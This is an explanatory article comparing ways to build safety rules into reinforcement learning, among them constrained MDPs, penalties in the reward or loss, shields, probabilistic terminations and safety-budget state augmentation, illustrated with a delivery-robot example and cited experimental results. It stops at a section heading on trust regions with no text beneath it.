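# Safety constraints in reinforcement learning: building them into the Markov decision process or adding them to the loss

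## Where a safety rule can enter reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds rules for the agent to follow, such as a limit on collisions or on drug doses. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the field's goal as maximising performance while satisfying safety constraints, both during training and in deployment. A designer can write such a rule into the agent's decision problem, which researchers usually model as a Markov decision process, or add a term to the loss, the quantity that the training algorithm minimises. These two options overlap more than their names suggest.

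### The decision problem and the loss

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

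For example, suppose a delivery robot starts each trip at a depot, where it chooses between a road and a shortcut. A delivery by the slow road earns a reward of 6. The shortcut crosses a loading yard and earns 10, but on one shortcut trip in ten the robot bumps into someone working in the yard. Each trip is one episode. For simplicity, the reward and any bump come with the first action, so discounting doesn't change the totals.

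The policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. It is usually a neural network, but the robot's policy needs only one number, the probability p of taking the shortcut. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and J(π) is its average over the randomness in the policy and the environment. For the robot, J = 6(1 − p) + 10p = 6 + 4p. With no safety rule, the best policy is p = 1, and the robot bumps into someone on a tenth of its trips.

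The robot does not know these numbers and has to learn from the trips it makes. Policy gradient methods change the policy's parameters θ in the direction that raises J fastest, which they estimate from samples. They rely on an identity that *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) calls the log-derivative trick. For an episode with one action and return R, the gradient of J is the average of R × ∇ log π(a | s). In longer episodes, each action gets a term like this, weighted by the rewards that come after it. Suppose p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and the robot currently takes the shortcut half the time. A shortcut trip then contributes 10 × 0.5 = 5 to the estimate, and a road trip contributes 6 × (−0.5) = −3. The average, 1, is positive, so the update raises p.

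Machine-learning software minimises losses, so programmers construct a loss that yields this update. OpenAI's *Part 3*, an introductory chapter on policy optimisation, describes it in a code comment as a "loss function whose gradient, for the right data, is policy gradient". For the robot, it is the average of −R log π(a | s) over recent trips. Unlike an image classifier's loss, it does not measure error, and its value alone means little. The reward helps define the task, and the loss is part of the method for learning it.

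The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q measures how much P differs from Q. It is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. If the robot's old policy had p = 0.5 and its new one has p = 0.2, the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is about 0.19.

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair, x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a). Multiplying each share by the reward for that pair and summing gives (1 − γ)J(π), where J(π) is the expected return, so expected return is linear in the occupancy measure and also in the reward. Much of the argument in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) relies on this linearity.

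### A cost with a limit

A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a cost c(s, a), a number charged for unsafe events, and a cost limit d, the largest total of it that the designer allows. The cost return is the discounted sum of costs over an episode, and J_C(π) is its expected value. The problem is then

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

If there are several costs, each has its own limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), which presents a new algorithm for such problems, uses essentially this form and defines the feasible set as the policies that meet every limit. Belomestny and colleagues instead write the constraint as a second return that must stay above a threshold. Changing the sign converts one version into the other.

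If each bump counts as 1, then J_C = 0.1p. A limit of d = 0.02, which allows an average of one bump in fifty trips, makes every policy with p ≤ 0.2 feasible. The best of these policies has p = 0.2 and an expected return of 6.8.

So the solution is to take the shortcut at random on one trip in five. Such randomness is normal for CMDPs. A finite MDP without constraints always has an optimal policy that fixes one action for each state, and the same policy is optimal from every starting state. With a constraint, neither property is guaranteed. In a two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the agent either stays in the left-hand state or moves right, and β is the chance that an episode starts on the left. For β above one half, the best feasible policy stays with probability (2β − 1)/β, so the best behaviour depends on where episodes tend to begin.

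Randomising can be hard to defend to an operator who has to explain why a particular trip went through the yard. But without it, the best policy that meets the limits can be much worse. Even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general.

A limit on an average also permits bad episodes. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common ways to write the constraint. These differ in whether the limit applies to a whole episode or to every step, and in whether it must hold on average, with a chosen probability, or with probability one. For the robot, capping the probability of a bump at 0.02 gives the same answer as capping the expected number of bumps at 0.02, because a trip contains at most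 one. In longer episodes, the expected number of unsafe steps is at least as large as the probability of having any, so the same cap is more cautious when applied to the expected number. An almost-sure constraint, which must hold with probability one, is far stricter. If it rules out bumps altogether, the robot must go from taking the shortcut on one trip in five to never taking it (p = 0), which gives a return of 6.

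### Places to put the rule

Textbooks often present the available tools side by side. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, for example, covers CMDPs, action masks, shields and barrier functions in one chapter on safety. It helps to sort them by the part of the learning system that the designer changes. For the rule "avoid the shortcut" there are seven such places:

- The available actions. The designer deletes the shortcut from the robot's choices at the depot, or places a filter between the policy and the motors that rejects it. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose filter keeps a minimum distance to other vehicles, whatever action the policy proposes.
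- The transitions and the ending of the episode. A bump sends the robot to a failure state that it cannot leave, with the parcel undelivered. This lowers the average worth of the shortcut from 10 to 9, which still beats the road, so the ending is not enough by itself. Kushwaha and colleagues pair the failure state with a heavy penalty; here it would have to exceed 30 per bump.
- The observed state. Suppose an episode is a whole shift of deliveries. The designer can then show the policy how much of the shift's safety budget remains, so that the robot can switch to the road once the budget has run low.
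- The reward. The designer subtracts a fixed number λ, the penalty weight, for each bump.
- A separate cost with a limit, as in the CMDP above. The reward stays as it was.
- A term in the loss, or loss regulariser. The designer adds a multiple of the estimated expected cost, or some other function of it, to the quantity that the algorithm minimises. Not every regulariser is a safety rule: Belomestny and colleagues discuss entropy and KL terms whose purpose is to encourage exploration and make the optimisation more stable.
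- The size or shape of each update. The designer allows the next policy to differ from the current one only by a small KL divergence (a trust region), and may also exclude updates that would break the cost limit, as constrained policy optimisation does.

A system can combine several of these approaches. For example, a failure state deters the agent only if the reward makes reaching it worse than avoiding it, and an action filter can check the actions of a policy trained with another method.

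### Where the border blurs

With a fixed weight on expected cost, a penalty in the reward and a penalty in the loss amount to the same thing. Take the reward r − λc and use the linearity of expected return:

E(Σ γᵗ(rₜ − λcₜ)) = E(Σ γᵗrₜ) − λE(Σ γᵗcₜ), or J with reward r − λc = J_r − λJ_C.

The left-hand side is the expected return in an MDP whose reward contains the penalty. The right-hand side, with its sign reversed, is a loss with a cost term added to it. Kushwaha and colleagues and Wachi and colleagues both use this identity as the starting point for methods that include a constraint in the objective. For the robot with λ = 20, the reward version makes a shortcut trip worth 10 − 20 × 0.1 = 8 on average, so the expected return is 6 + 2p. The loss version starts from 6 + 4p and subtracts 20 × 0.1p, which also gives 6 + 2p. The two functions are equal for every policy, so their gradients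 are equal too, and one cannot tell from the objective alone whether the designer put the penalty in the reward or the loss.

Wachi and colleagues state the identity for a reward and a cost that share a discount factor γ. If the cost has its own discount factor γ_C, the weight on the cost at step t has to be λ(γ_C/γ)ᵗ, so the resulting reward depends on the time step as well as on the state and action.

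In practical algorithms, where the penalty is added can also change the updates, even when the goal is the same. Belouadah and colleagues train separate networks to predict future reward and future cost, and they clip the two terms separately. Clipping limits how much an update can gain by changing an action's probability. Clipping the terms before adding them can give a different update from clipping their sum, so the learning curves may differ too.

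Nonlinear terms are another matter. A barrier function grows without bound as a limit is approached from the safe side, and the algorithm in *IPO* (2019) uses a logarithmic one on expected cost. For a single limit the objective is

J(π) + (1/t) log(d − J_C(π)),

where a larger t makes the barrier sharper. For the robot this is 6 + 4p + (1/t) log(0.02 − 0.1p), and setting the derivative to zero gives p = 0.2 − 0.25/t. With t = 10 the robot takes the shortcut on 17.5 per cent of trips and earns 6.7, against 6.8 for the best feasible policy. A theorem in *IPO* bounds this shortfall by m/t for m constraints, provided that the optimal policy satisfies the limits with some room to spare. In the robot's case the shortfall is exactly 1/t, although the optimum there sits on the limit.

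No fixed reward on states and actions makes p = 0.175 the only optimum. Expected return is linear in p whatever rewards the designer assigns to the road and the shortcut, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, unless it is constant and every policy ties. The barrier makes the objective nonlinear in p, which no change to the reward can do.

*Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) treats the general case, in which the objective is any smooth function of the occupancy measure. A linear function corresponds to an ordinary reward. For a nonlinear function, the gradient has the same form as a policy gradient, but the reward is replaced by a pseudo-reward that depends on the current policy's occupancy measure. With the barrier, the robot in effect receives a penalty of 1/(t(d − J_C)) per bump. At t = 10, that penalty is 5 when the robot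 never takes the shortcut, 10 when p = 0.1, and 40 when p = 0.175, at which point the expected penalty cancels the shortcut's advantage of 4. An algorithm can recompute the penalty before each update and otherwise proceed as usual. The penalty is no longer part of the environment, though, because its size for the same bump depends on how the robot behaves on its other trips.

### A problem statement still needs an algorithm

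Wachi and colleagues divide safe reinforcement learning into formulating the problem and then optimising the policy. The CMDP is part of the formulation. It defines which policies are acceptable and which of those is best, but not how to find it.

For a small model with known transition probabilities, a linear programme can solve the constrained problem directly, without a penalty. Kushwaha and colleagues trace this method to the mathematician Eitan Altman. The unknowns are the occupancy shares x(s, a). Expected return and expected cost are both linear in these shares, and so is the condition that every visit to a state comes from an episode starting there or a transition into it. Standard software can solve the programme, and dividing x(s, a) by the total share for state s gives the policy.

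That method needs the transition probabilities and a table of all states and actions, and a robot that learns from camera images has neither. Belouadah and colleagues sort the algorithms for this harder setting into three families. Trust-region methods solve an approximate version of the constrained problem at each update. Primal-dual methods use a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts according to how far the policy exceeds the limit. Penalty methods subtract a weighted cost term from the reward objective, and their success depends on tuning the weight carefully. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) has a longer list, which also includes formal verification and Lyapunov functions, a tool from control theory for proving that a system stays within bounds.

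Two of the three families in Belouadah and colleagues' scheme work through penalties, and the loss in their own algorithm includes two penalties. One is a multiplier times the estimated excess over the limit, and the other is a quadratic term that applies only when there is an excess. Yet the problem the algorithm is meant to solve is a CMDP with no penalty in it. Asking whether a CMDP is better than a penalty therefore partly compares a problem with a method for solving it. It is more useful to compare designs, each of which pairs a statement of the rule with a means of enforcing it.

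There are three competing views of where a safety rule belongs. The first is to change the actions, transitions, observed states or rewards in the environment model, then run an ordinary learning algorithm on the result. The second is to state a limit and optimise within it, so that the limit itself constrains every update. The third is to add a penalty to the loss, with a weight that may be fixed, adjusted during training, or made to rise steeply near the limit.

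## The case for changing the environment model

A learning algorithm interacts with its environment only by sending an action and receiving a new state and a reward. If the designer builds the safety rule into that exchange, the algorithm has a single objective, and the designer can later switch to a better algorithm without changing the rule. The state can also include information that the agent needs to follow the rule, such as how much of its safety budget remains. A policy trained under a cost limit or a penalty usually lacks this information, so it chooses from the current state alone, even when the safe choice depends on what happened earlier in the episode.

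The level of protection depends on what the designer changes. Removing actions can prevent every breach, but it requires a model of the dynamics. Ending the episode or tracking a budget requires only a way to measure breaches, but the agent has to commit some breaches to learn.

### Removing unsafe actions

The simplest tool is an action mask, which lists the actions the agent may not choose in each state. At the delivery robot's depot, for example, the mask would rule out the shortcut. Handwritten masks work when the danger is immediate. They are much harder to write when an action does no harm now but makes it impossible to avoid breaking a constraint later, as when a car accelerates toward a cliff until it can no longer stop in time.

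A shield is a mask that a program computes by planning ahead with a model of the dynamics. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought the idea into reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, users draw off between 0 and 1, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The agent has to save energy without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level.

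The program computes the shield by solving a game in which the controller picks the valve setting and an opponent picks the worst inflow and outflow that the model allows. The solution is the set of states from which the controller can stay safe forever. The shield permits only actions that are certain to stay in that set, and the agent can choose any of them. For instance, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second would add 6 litres.

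The designer can place the shield before the agent, to give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, to replace any unsafe action it chooses. A shield placed before the agent creates a new MDP in which each state offers fewer actions and includes the shield's memory, such as how long ago the valve moved. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs therefore converges on this one. The same is true of a shield placed after the agent, provided that its rule for choosing replacements stays fixed. A shield placed after the agent has to stay on after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield corrects.

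In a driving simulation, Alshiekh and colleagues found that an unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and left the agent's performance unchanged. Computing the shields for the tank, the car and two grid worlds took two seconds or less. However, the researchers could write down the safety-relevant dynamics of all these problems, and in *Seaquest* the shield took its inputs directly from the simulator's internal state.

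A designer who wants a shield needs a formal statement of the rule, a way to observe whatever the rule depends on, and a model of how actions affect it. The model can be coarse. It needs no rewards and, for a rule that must always hold, no probabilities. But it has to include everything that the real system might do. If the inflow to the tank can reach 3 litres a second and the model leaves this out, the guarantee is void, because the game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller and the shield therefore makes no provision for it. Alshiekh and colleagues call this need for a model the main downside of their approach, and argue that it is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the absence of shields from everyday practice to the work and expertise that modelling requires. To address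 this, the paper extends Tempest, a tool that computes shields, and supplies ready-made models for a popular family of grid worlds.

### Ending the episode

Termination needs no such model. The designer only has to detect a breach when it happens and cut off the rewards that would have followed. The deterrent is the loss of those rewards, so it is weak for the delivery robot, whose episode is a single trip, and strong for a walking robot that earns reward at every step.

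Cutting off all reward at the first breach can also stop the agent from learning anything. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, trained a four-legged robot under more than 60 constraints on torques, joint speeds, contact forces and style of gait. A version that ended the rewards at any violation earned a total reward of zero. Their own method, constraints as terminations, ends them only with some probability δ, which grows with the size of the violation:

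δ = maxᵢ pᵢ · min(cᵢ⁺/cᵢᵐᵃˣ, 1).

Here cᵢ⁺ is the amount by which the robot exceeds constraint i, cᵢᵐᵃˣ is a running estimate of the largest recent violation, and pᵢ is the highest termination probability the designer allows for that constraint. The algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ, rather than randomly deciding whether to end the episode and reset the simulation. This change takes a few extra lines of code.

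Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.9, so its discounted return is 10. A violation with δ = 0.25 cuts this to 7.5. The robot still gains by violating the constraint if doing so adds more than 3.33 to the reward for that step, since 0.75 × 13.33 = 10. When pᵢ is below 1, a large enough gain can therefore outweigh a violation, and the gain needed rises and falls with the reward the agent expects later. When pᵢ = 1, a large enough violation wipes out the current reward and all future reward, so no gain can make up for it.

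Chane-Sane and colleagues set pᵢ to 1 for collisions and foot forces. For all other constraints, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. On flat ground in simulation, their policy earned a reward of 682.9 and exceeded a torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. A policy trained with a penalty in the loss earned 593.2 and exceeded a limit 8 per cent of the time. The researchers then ran policies trained with their method on a real robot, which climbed stairs, a steep slope and a high platform.

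The method assumes that rewards are never negative, since an agent that expects a negative future would gain by ending it. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, showed that this assumption clashes with a common habit in robotics. Engineers usually subtract penalties for power use and jerky movement from the reward. If r⁺ is the reward for the task and λψ the penalty, termination turns r⁺ − λψ into

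(1 − δ)r⁺ − (1 − δ)λψ,

so a violation shrinks the penalty along with the reward. With a task reward of 3 and a power penalty of 4, for example, a violation with δ = 0.25 improves the step's total from −1 to −0.75. The effect is worst where it matters most, because power use rises with torque and joint speed, which the constraints are there to limit. The researchers therefore replaced each penalty with a bounded reward for the opposite behaviour, exp(−ψ/μ), where μ sets the scale. Every term in the reward was then non-negative, and a violation could only lower the total.

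Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues tested the result on 5,000 simulated robots, each with four legs and an arm, under lunar gravity. None fell, hit the ground with anything but its feet, or exceeded the limit on foot impact, the three events for which pᵢ was 1. The robots exceeded the knee-torque limit 0.006 per cent of the time, against 13.92 per cent for a policy trained without the softer constraints. But they broke the speed limit of 0.25 metres a second 11.58 per cent of the time. The most distant targets were 2.5 metres away and episodes lasted ten seconds, so robots had to average the full speed limit to reach them, and speeding gained more reward than it lost. The researchers therefore describe soft constraints as strong preferences rather than guarantees. They also point out that, because δ takes the maximum over the constraints, breaking several at once is penalised no more than the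 worst violation alone.

### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

Many safety rules allow some cost over an episode, and then the right action depends on how much cost the agent has already incurred. Suppose the delivery robot makes ten trips in a shift and must never bump into people more than once in that time. If the state records whether a bump has happened, the robot can take the shortcut until the first bump and the road from then on. It averages about 6.5 shortcut trips per shift and earns about 86. Without that record, it can risk the shortcut on only one trip and earns 64.

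Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a general method in *Sauté RL* (short for "safety augmented"). They minimise a task cost c, which is the same as maximising the reward −c. A separate, non-negative safety cost l counts against a budget d.

The method first adds a variable z to the state. It starts at d, and after each step it becomes

z′ = (z − l)/γ_l,

where γ_l is the discount factor for safety costs. If γ_l is 1, this is plain subtraction. If γ_l is smaller, later costs count for less, and the division restates the remaining budget in the units of the next step. With γ_l = 0.9 and a budget of 2, a cost of 1 leaves 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The new value depends only on the old one and on what happened in the current step, so the pair (s, z) still has the Markov property.

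Next, the method changes the task cost. The cost remains c while z is at least zero and becomes infinite at every step once z is negative. Because l is never negative, z cannot recover after it falls below zero, so checking z at every step is equivalent to checking the total. Computers cannot train on infinite costs, so in practice the method uses a large finite cost n.

Suppose an episode has a budget of 2, a safety discount of 1, and safety costs of 1, 0, 1 and 1. Then z runs 2, 1, 1, 0, −1. The agent incurs the ordinary cost for the first four steps, since z is not yet negative when each begins, and n for every step after that. At the fourth step z is 0, so any further safety cost will break the limit. A policy that observes z can distinguish this step from the first, even if everything else in the state looks the same. In a follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*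 (2022), Sootla and colleagues draw two routes that cross inside a hazardous area. Either route is short enough to be safe, but a robot that switches routes at the crossing may exceed its budget, so it needs to know which route it arrived by.

The new problem has no constraint, and its best achievable cost V satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s, z) = minₐ [c̃ₙ(s, z, a) + γ_c E V(s′, z′)],

where c̃ₙ is the modified cost and γ_c the discount factor for the task. In words, the best total from any state is the cost of the best action plus the discounted best total from wherever that action leads. Many learning algorithms rely on this relation to judge long futures from single steps. Sootla and colleagues prove it for every finite n, under mild conditions such as bounded costs and a closed, bounded set of actions. They also prove that the optimal policy needs to know only s and z. For an ordinary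 CMDP, they note, it is unclear what the equivalent of the Bellman equation would be.

A further theorem connects the method to the almost-sure constraint. If a policy is optimal for the problem with infinite costs and its expected cost is finite, then it is also the best policy among those that stay within the budget with probability one. This is because any positive probability of exceeding the budget would make the expected cost infinite, so a policy with finite expected cost must stay within the budget with probability one. Among such policies, both problems minimise the same task cost.

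The theorem does not cover the finite n that the algorithm uses. As n grows, the optimal values converge to those of the infinite-cost problem, but for any particular n the optimal policy may still sometimes exceed the safety budget. With a finite n, Sauté is strictly speaking a penalty method, but its penalty depends on the total safety cost so far in the episode, which an ordinary penalty per unsafe step does not take into account.

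All of this happens in the environment, so the implementation is a small wrapper around a simulator. Sootla and colleagues applied it to two algorithms that learn a model of the environment and three standard ones that don't, including trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Other researchers have put a Lagrange multiplier in the state instead of the remaining budget.

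### Safe on average, unsafe in single episodes

For each experiment, Sootla and colleagues trained with five random seeds and ran 100 evaluation episodes per policy. In the first task, an agent swings a pendulum upright while avoiding a range of unsafe angles, with a budget of 30. No episode went over budget with the Sauté version of any of the three model-free algorithms. Some episodes went over budget with the Lagrange multiplier versions and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which builds a limit on expected cost into TRPO's updates. Five hundred episodes without a breach are good evidence, but they cannot establish that a method stays within budget with probability one, because they are compatible with a breach in roughly one episode out of 170.

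The double pendulum task shows more clearly what a limit on average cost permits. The researchers designed it so that doing it well incurs safety costs. CPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO both met the limit on average, but their safety costs were high from some starting positions and very low from others. Some of their episodes were about as unsafe as those of TRPO with no safety rule. The dynamics are deterministic, so randomness in the environment did not cause this variation. A limit on the average allows a policy to offset dangerous episodes with cautious ones, which does not protect people who are present during the dangerous ones.

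The same pattern appears in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot, either Point or Car, has to reach a goal near a hazardous area, and each time step inside the area adds 1 to the safety cost. The budget for this cost was 20. The table gives the safety cost per episode during training. The 90th percentile is the value that nine in ten episodes did not exceed.

| Method | Point: mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Car: mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
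|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no safety rule | 16.18 | 52 | 55.08 | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 |
| CPO | 17.92 | 52 | 58.04 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 19.21 | 52 | 55.05 | 16.65 | 51 | 64.07 |
| Sauté TRPO | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Every mean is below 20, yet with the first three methods at least one episode in ten had a cost of more than twice the budget. This reflects the choice of budget more than it reflects CPO, because the researchers set the budget near the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, which left a method that limits the average with almost nothing to correct. Reacher, a robot-arm task with a budget of 10, is a fairer test because unconstrained TRPO averaged 18.15. CPO reduced the mean to 9.95 with a 99th percentile of 13.18, while Sauté had a 99th percentile of 9.12.

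Sauté was not perfectly safe in Safety Gym either. At least 99 per cent of its Point episodes had zero safety cost, so its mean cost of 0.19 implies that the rest averaged 19 or more, and Sootla and colleagues report a few outliers above the limit. It also scored slightly lower than CPO on the Point task (2.77 against 2.93), largely because of a few episodes in which the robot seems to have stayed safe at the expense of reaching the goal.

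Since the budget is the starting value of z, an operator can change it after training. On the double pendulum, policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, although some episodes exceeded the budget. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within budget more reliably. Including z in the state matters less when all episodes start alike. When the researchers removed z from the pendulum swing-up, where every evaluation began near the same position, the results hardly changed. On the double pendulum, the policy without z became over-cautious, left part of the budget unused and did the task much worse.

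### What the budget variable costs

Sauté does not protect against violations during training, because the agent learns to avoid exceeding the safety budget by exceeding it. Sootla and colleagues call this a major unsolved problem, and in their follow-up they try to reduce the number of violations by starting with a strict budget and gradually relaxing it. The state also grows by one variable per constraint, which can slow learning, and the original method does not handle several constraints at once.

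The designer also has to choose the penalty n. On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high safety costs. Such episodes became more common again at 10,000 and 100,000, probably because penalties that large cause numerical problems when task costs are between 0 and 1. The differences were small, but n still needs tuning, and avoiding penalty tuning is part of the appeal of this approach.

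An almost-sure limit may also be impossible to meet. Safety Gym normally places hazards at random, but Sootla and colleagues fixed the hazards' positions to avoid unsolvable cases.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) uses a budget variable for a limit on the long-run average instead of an almost-sure limit. The variable tracks the cumulative violation, so it rises where Sauté's z falls. The method subtracts the increase in a function Φ of this variable from each reward. Φ is zero while the agent is within the limit, then grows quadratically, and eventually linearly. The intermediate values of Φ cancel in the sum, so the total over T steps is the ordinary reward minus the final value of Φ. Because the slope of Φ is bounded, no single step brings an enormous penalty.

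For problems with finitely many states and unknown transition probabilities, Yu and colleagues prove that the reward lost to learning and the total violation both grow roughly as √T. The rate for earlier algorithms that were fast enough to run was T^(2/3). The improvement comes from keeping the reward function fixed, whereas adjusting a Lagrange multiplier changes the reward that the algorithm is learning to maximise. The guarantee covers only the accumulated total violation, so individual stretches can still be dangerous.

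### Restricting actions by the risk that remains

A shield can prevent the breaches that Sauté allows during training, because it acts before they happen. But a classical shield is too strict for the delivery robot, because it blocks any action with even a tiny chance of harm, including the shortcut. Researchers have therefore looked for shields that permit a chosen amount of risk.

An early version, the δ-shield (this δ is unrelated to terminations), blocks any action that raises the probability of eventual harm by more than a chosen factor. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that this doesn't guarantee any limit on the total risk, since a series of individually acceptable risks can add up to more than the limit. They also prove that no shield can both guarantee such a limit and allow every safe policy.

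In their counterexample, an episode leads to one of two situations with equal probability, and each offers a harmless action and one that always ends in disaster. The probability of disaster may be at most 0.5, so a safe policy can take the disastrous action in one situation but not in both. The shield, however, observes only the situation that arises. If it permits the disastrous action in both, it lets through a policy that always ends in disaster, and if it blocks the action in either one, it interferes with a safe policy.

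In response, Heck and colleagues propose shields that select which safe policies to allow and become more permissive as they process more recorded decisions. In their experiments, these shields were much more permissive than the other safe shields, but they can require many recorded decisions.

Another solution is to make the agent commit in advance to how it will allocate risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds to the state a safety level q, the largest probability of harm still allowed from there. With each action, the agent also declares what q will be in every state that might follow. The average of these levels, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current q, and no level may be lower than the smallest probability of harm achievable from its state. In the two-situation example, the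 agent has to decide beforehand which situation gets the risk.

The delivery robot would start at the depot with q = 0.02, the limit on its probability of a bump. A bump has level 1 and every other outcome can have level 0, so taking the shortcut with probability p uses 0.1p of this limit. The shielded environment therefore allows exactly the policies with p ≤ 0.2, and an ordinary algorithm that maximises reward in it will find the best policy that meets the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, for finite MDPs, every policy available to the agent in the shielded environment meets the limit, both during and after training, and that the best of these policies solves the original constrained problem.

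They tested the shield on a media-streaming task, four grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The shielded agent learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that clips its updates, and stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO also appeared to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward in all the tasks. The shield enlarges both the state and the set of actions, and in two of the grid worlds the agent learned much more slowly than PPO without a shield, partly because the safe route was harder to find than the direct one. The comparison is also uneven because the shield had accurate transition probabilities for everything relevant to safety, which CPO and Lagrangian PPO do not use.

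*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that designers seldom have such knowledge in practice, and much of the work of the past two years tries to reduce how much they need. Its method computes a shield for a set of possible transition probabilities and guarantees that the limit holds even for the worst of them. If the set comes from sampled data, the guarantee holds with high confidence, and more samples make the shield less restrictive. Brorholt (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. This shield may be conservative at first and adapts as the agent's experience improves the estimates.

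Two other methods can work without an explicit model of the dynamics. *RECREG* (2026) has a mode that directly estimates a safety critic, a function that predicts how risky an action is, and it guarantees that the shield converges as learning proceeds. *ProSh* (2025) also tracks the remaining risk in the state, and its guarantee during training depends on the accuracy of its backup policy's critic. Its theory covers only deterministic environments. A critic that learns from experience is least reliable at the start of training, when the agent has seen little of what can go wrong. *ProSh* leaves to future work a safety margin that adjusts to the critic's accuracy.

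## The case for a stated limit: constrained policy optimisation

A plain constrained MDP, with its separate cost and limit, needs neither the model of the dynamics that shields require nor the extra state variable that safety budgets require. Supporters of this approach argue that a limit is a better way to state a safety rule than a penalty, whichever algorithm enforces it. They also argue that an algorithm can stay within the limit while it is still learning, which constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is designed to do.

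### Separate numbers for reward and safety

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, base their argument on engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards. They see two problems with relying on the reward alone, which requires the designer to choose a penalty for going near a hazard. First, no formula converts a safety requirement into the right penalty, so the designer finds out only after training whether the penalty was too small or too severe. Second, a penalty that produces a safe final policy does not keep the agent safe during training.

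OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the first problem with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay enough, the car does best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. The delivery robot behaves the same way. With a fine of 50 per bump, a shortcut trip is worth 10 − 50 × 0.1 = 5, so the robot keeps to the road. If customers start paying 12 for a delivery by the shortcut, the trip is worth 7 with the fine unchanged, and the robot takes the shortcut every time. A limit of 0.02 bumps per trip still requires p ≤ 0.2 after the price change.

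Ray and colleagues add that reducing costs below a certain level generally doesn't make a system usefully safer. A limit can be set at that level, whereas a penalty keeps rewarding further reductions. This argument suits wear on a joint better than collisions with people, where it is hard to call any rate above zero good enough. They also conjecture that costs transfer between tasks more easily than rewards, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

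*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes an argument about accountability that applies to deep learning in general. A limit has the same units as the thing it limits, such as bumps per trip, so the claim that a model meets it is either true or false. An auditor can check the claim and an outsider can contest it. Relaxing the limit from 0.02 to 0.05 visibly changes the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but the weight has no meaning on its own, so the change can pass for routine tuning. If the shortcut earns the robot 10, cutting the fine from 50 to 35 moves the robot from never crossing the yard to always crossing it.

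Much of this benefit comes from stating a limit, which a developer can do without training on it. For example, the developer could train the robot with a fine, publish a limit of 0.02 and test the finished policy against it. Ramirez and colleagues accept that one can still measure the level a penalised model reaches, but they object that the penalised problem contains no stated level to compare it with. A developer can also get around a limit by quietly narrowing the definition of a bump.

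Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints only where requirements are not negotiable, and accept penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. They also do not argue for CPO in particular. For large neural networks, they suggest starting with Lagrange multipliers, because methods that solve a constrained subproblem at every step become computationally demanding at that scale.

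### Trust regions

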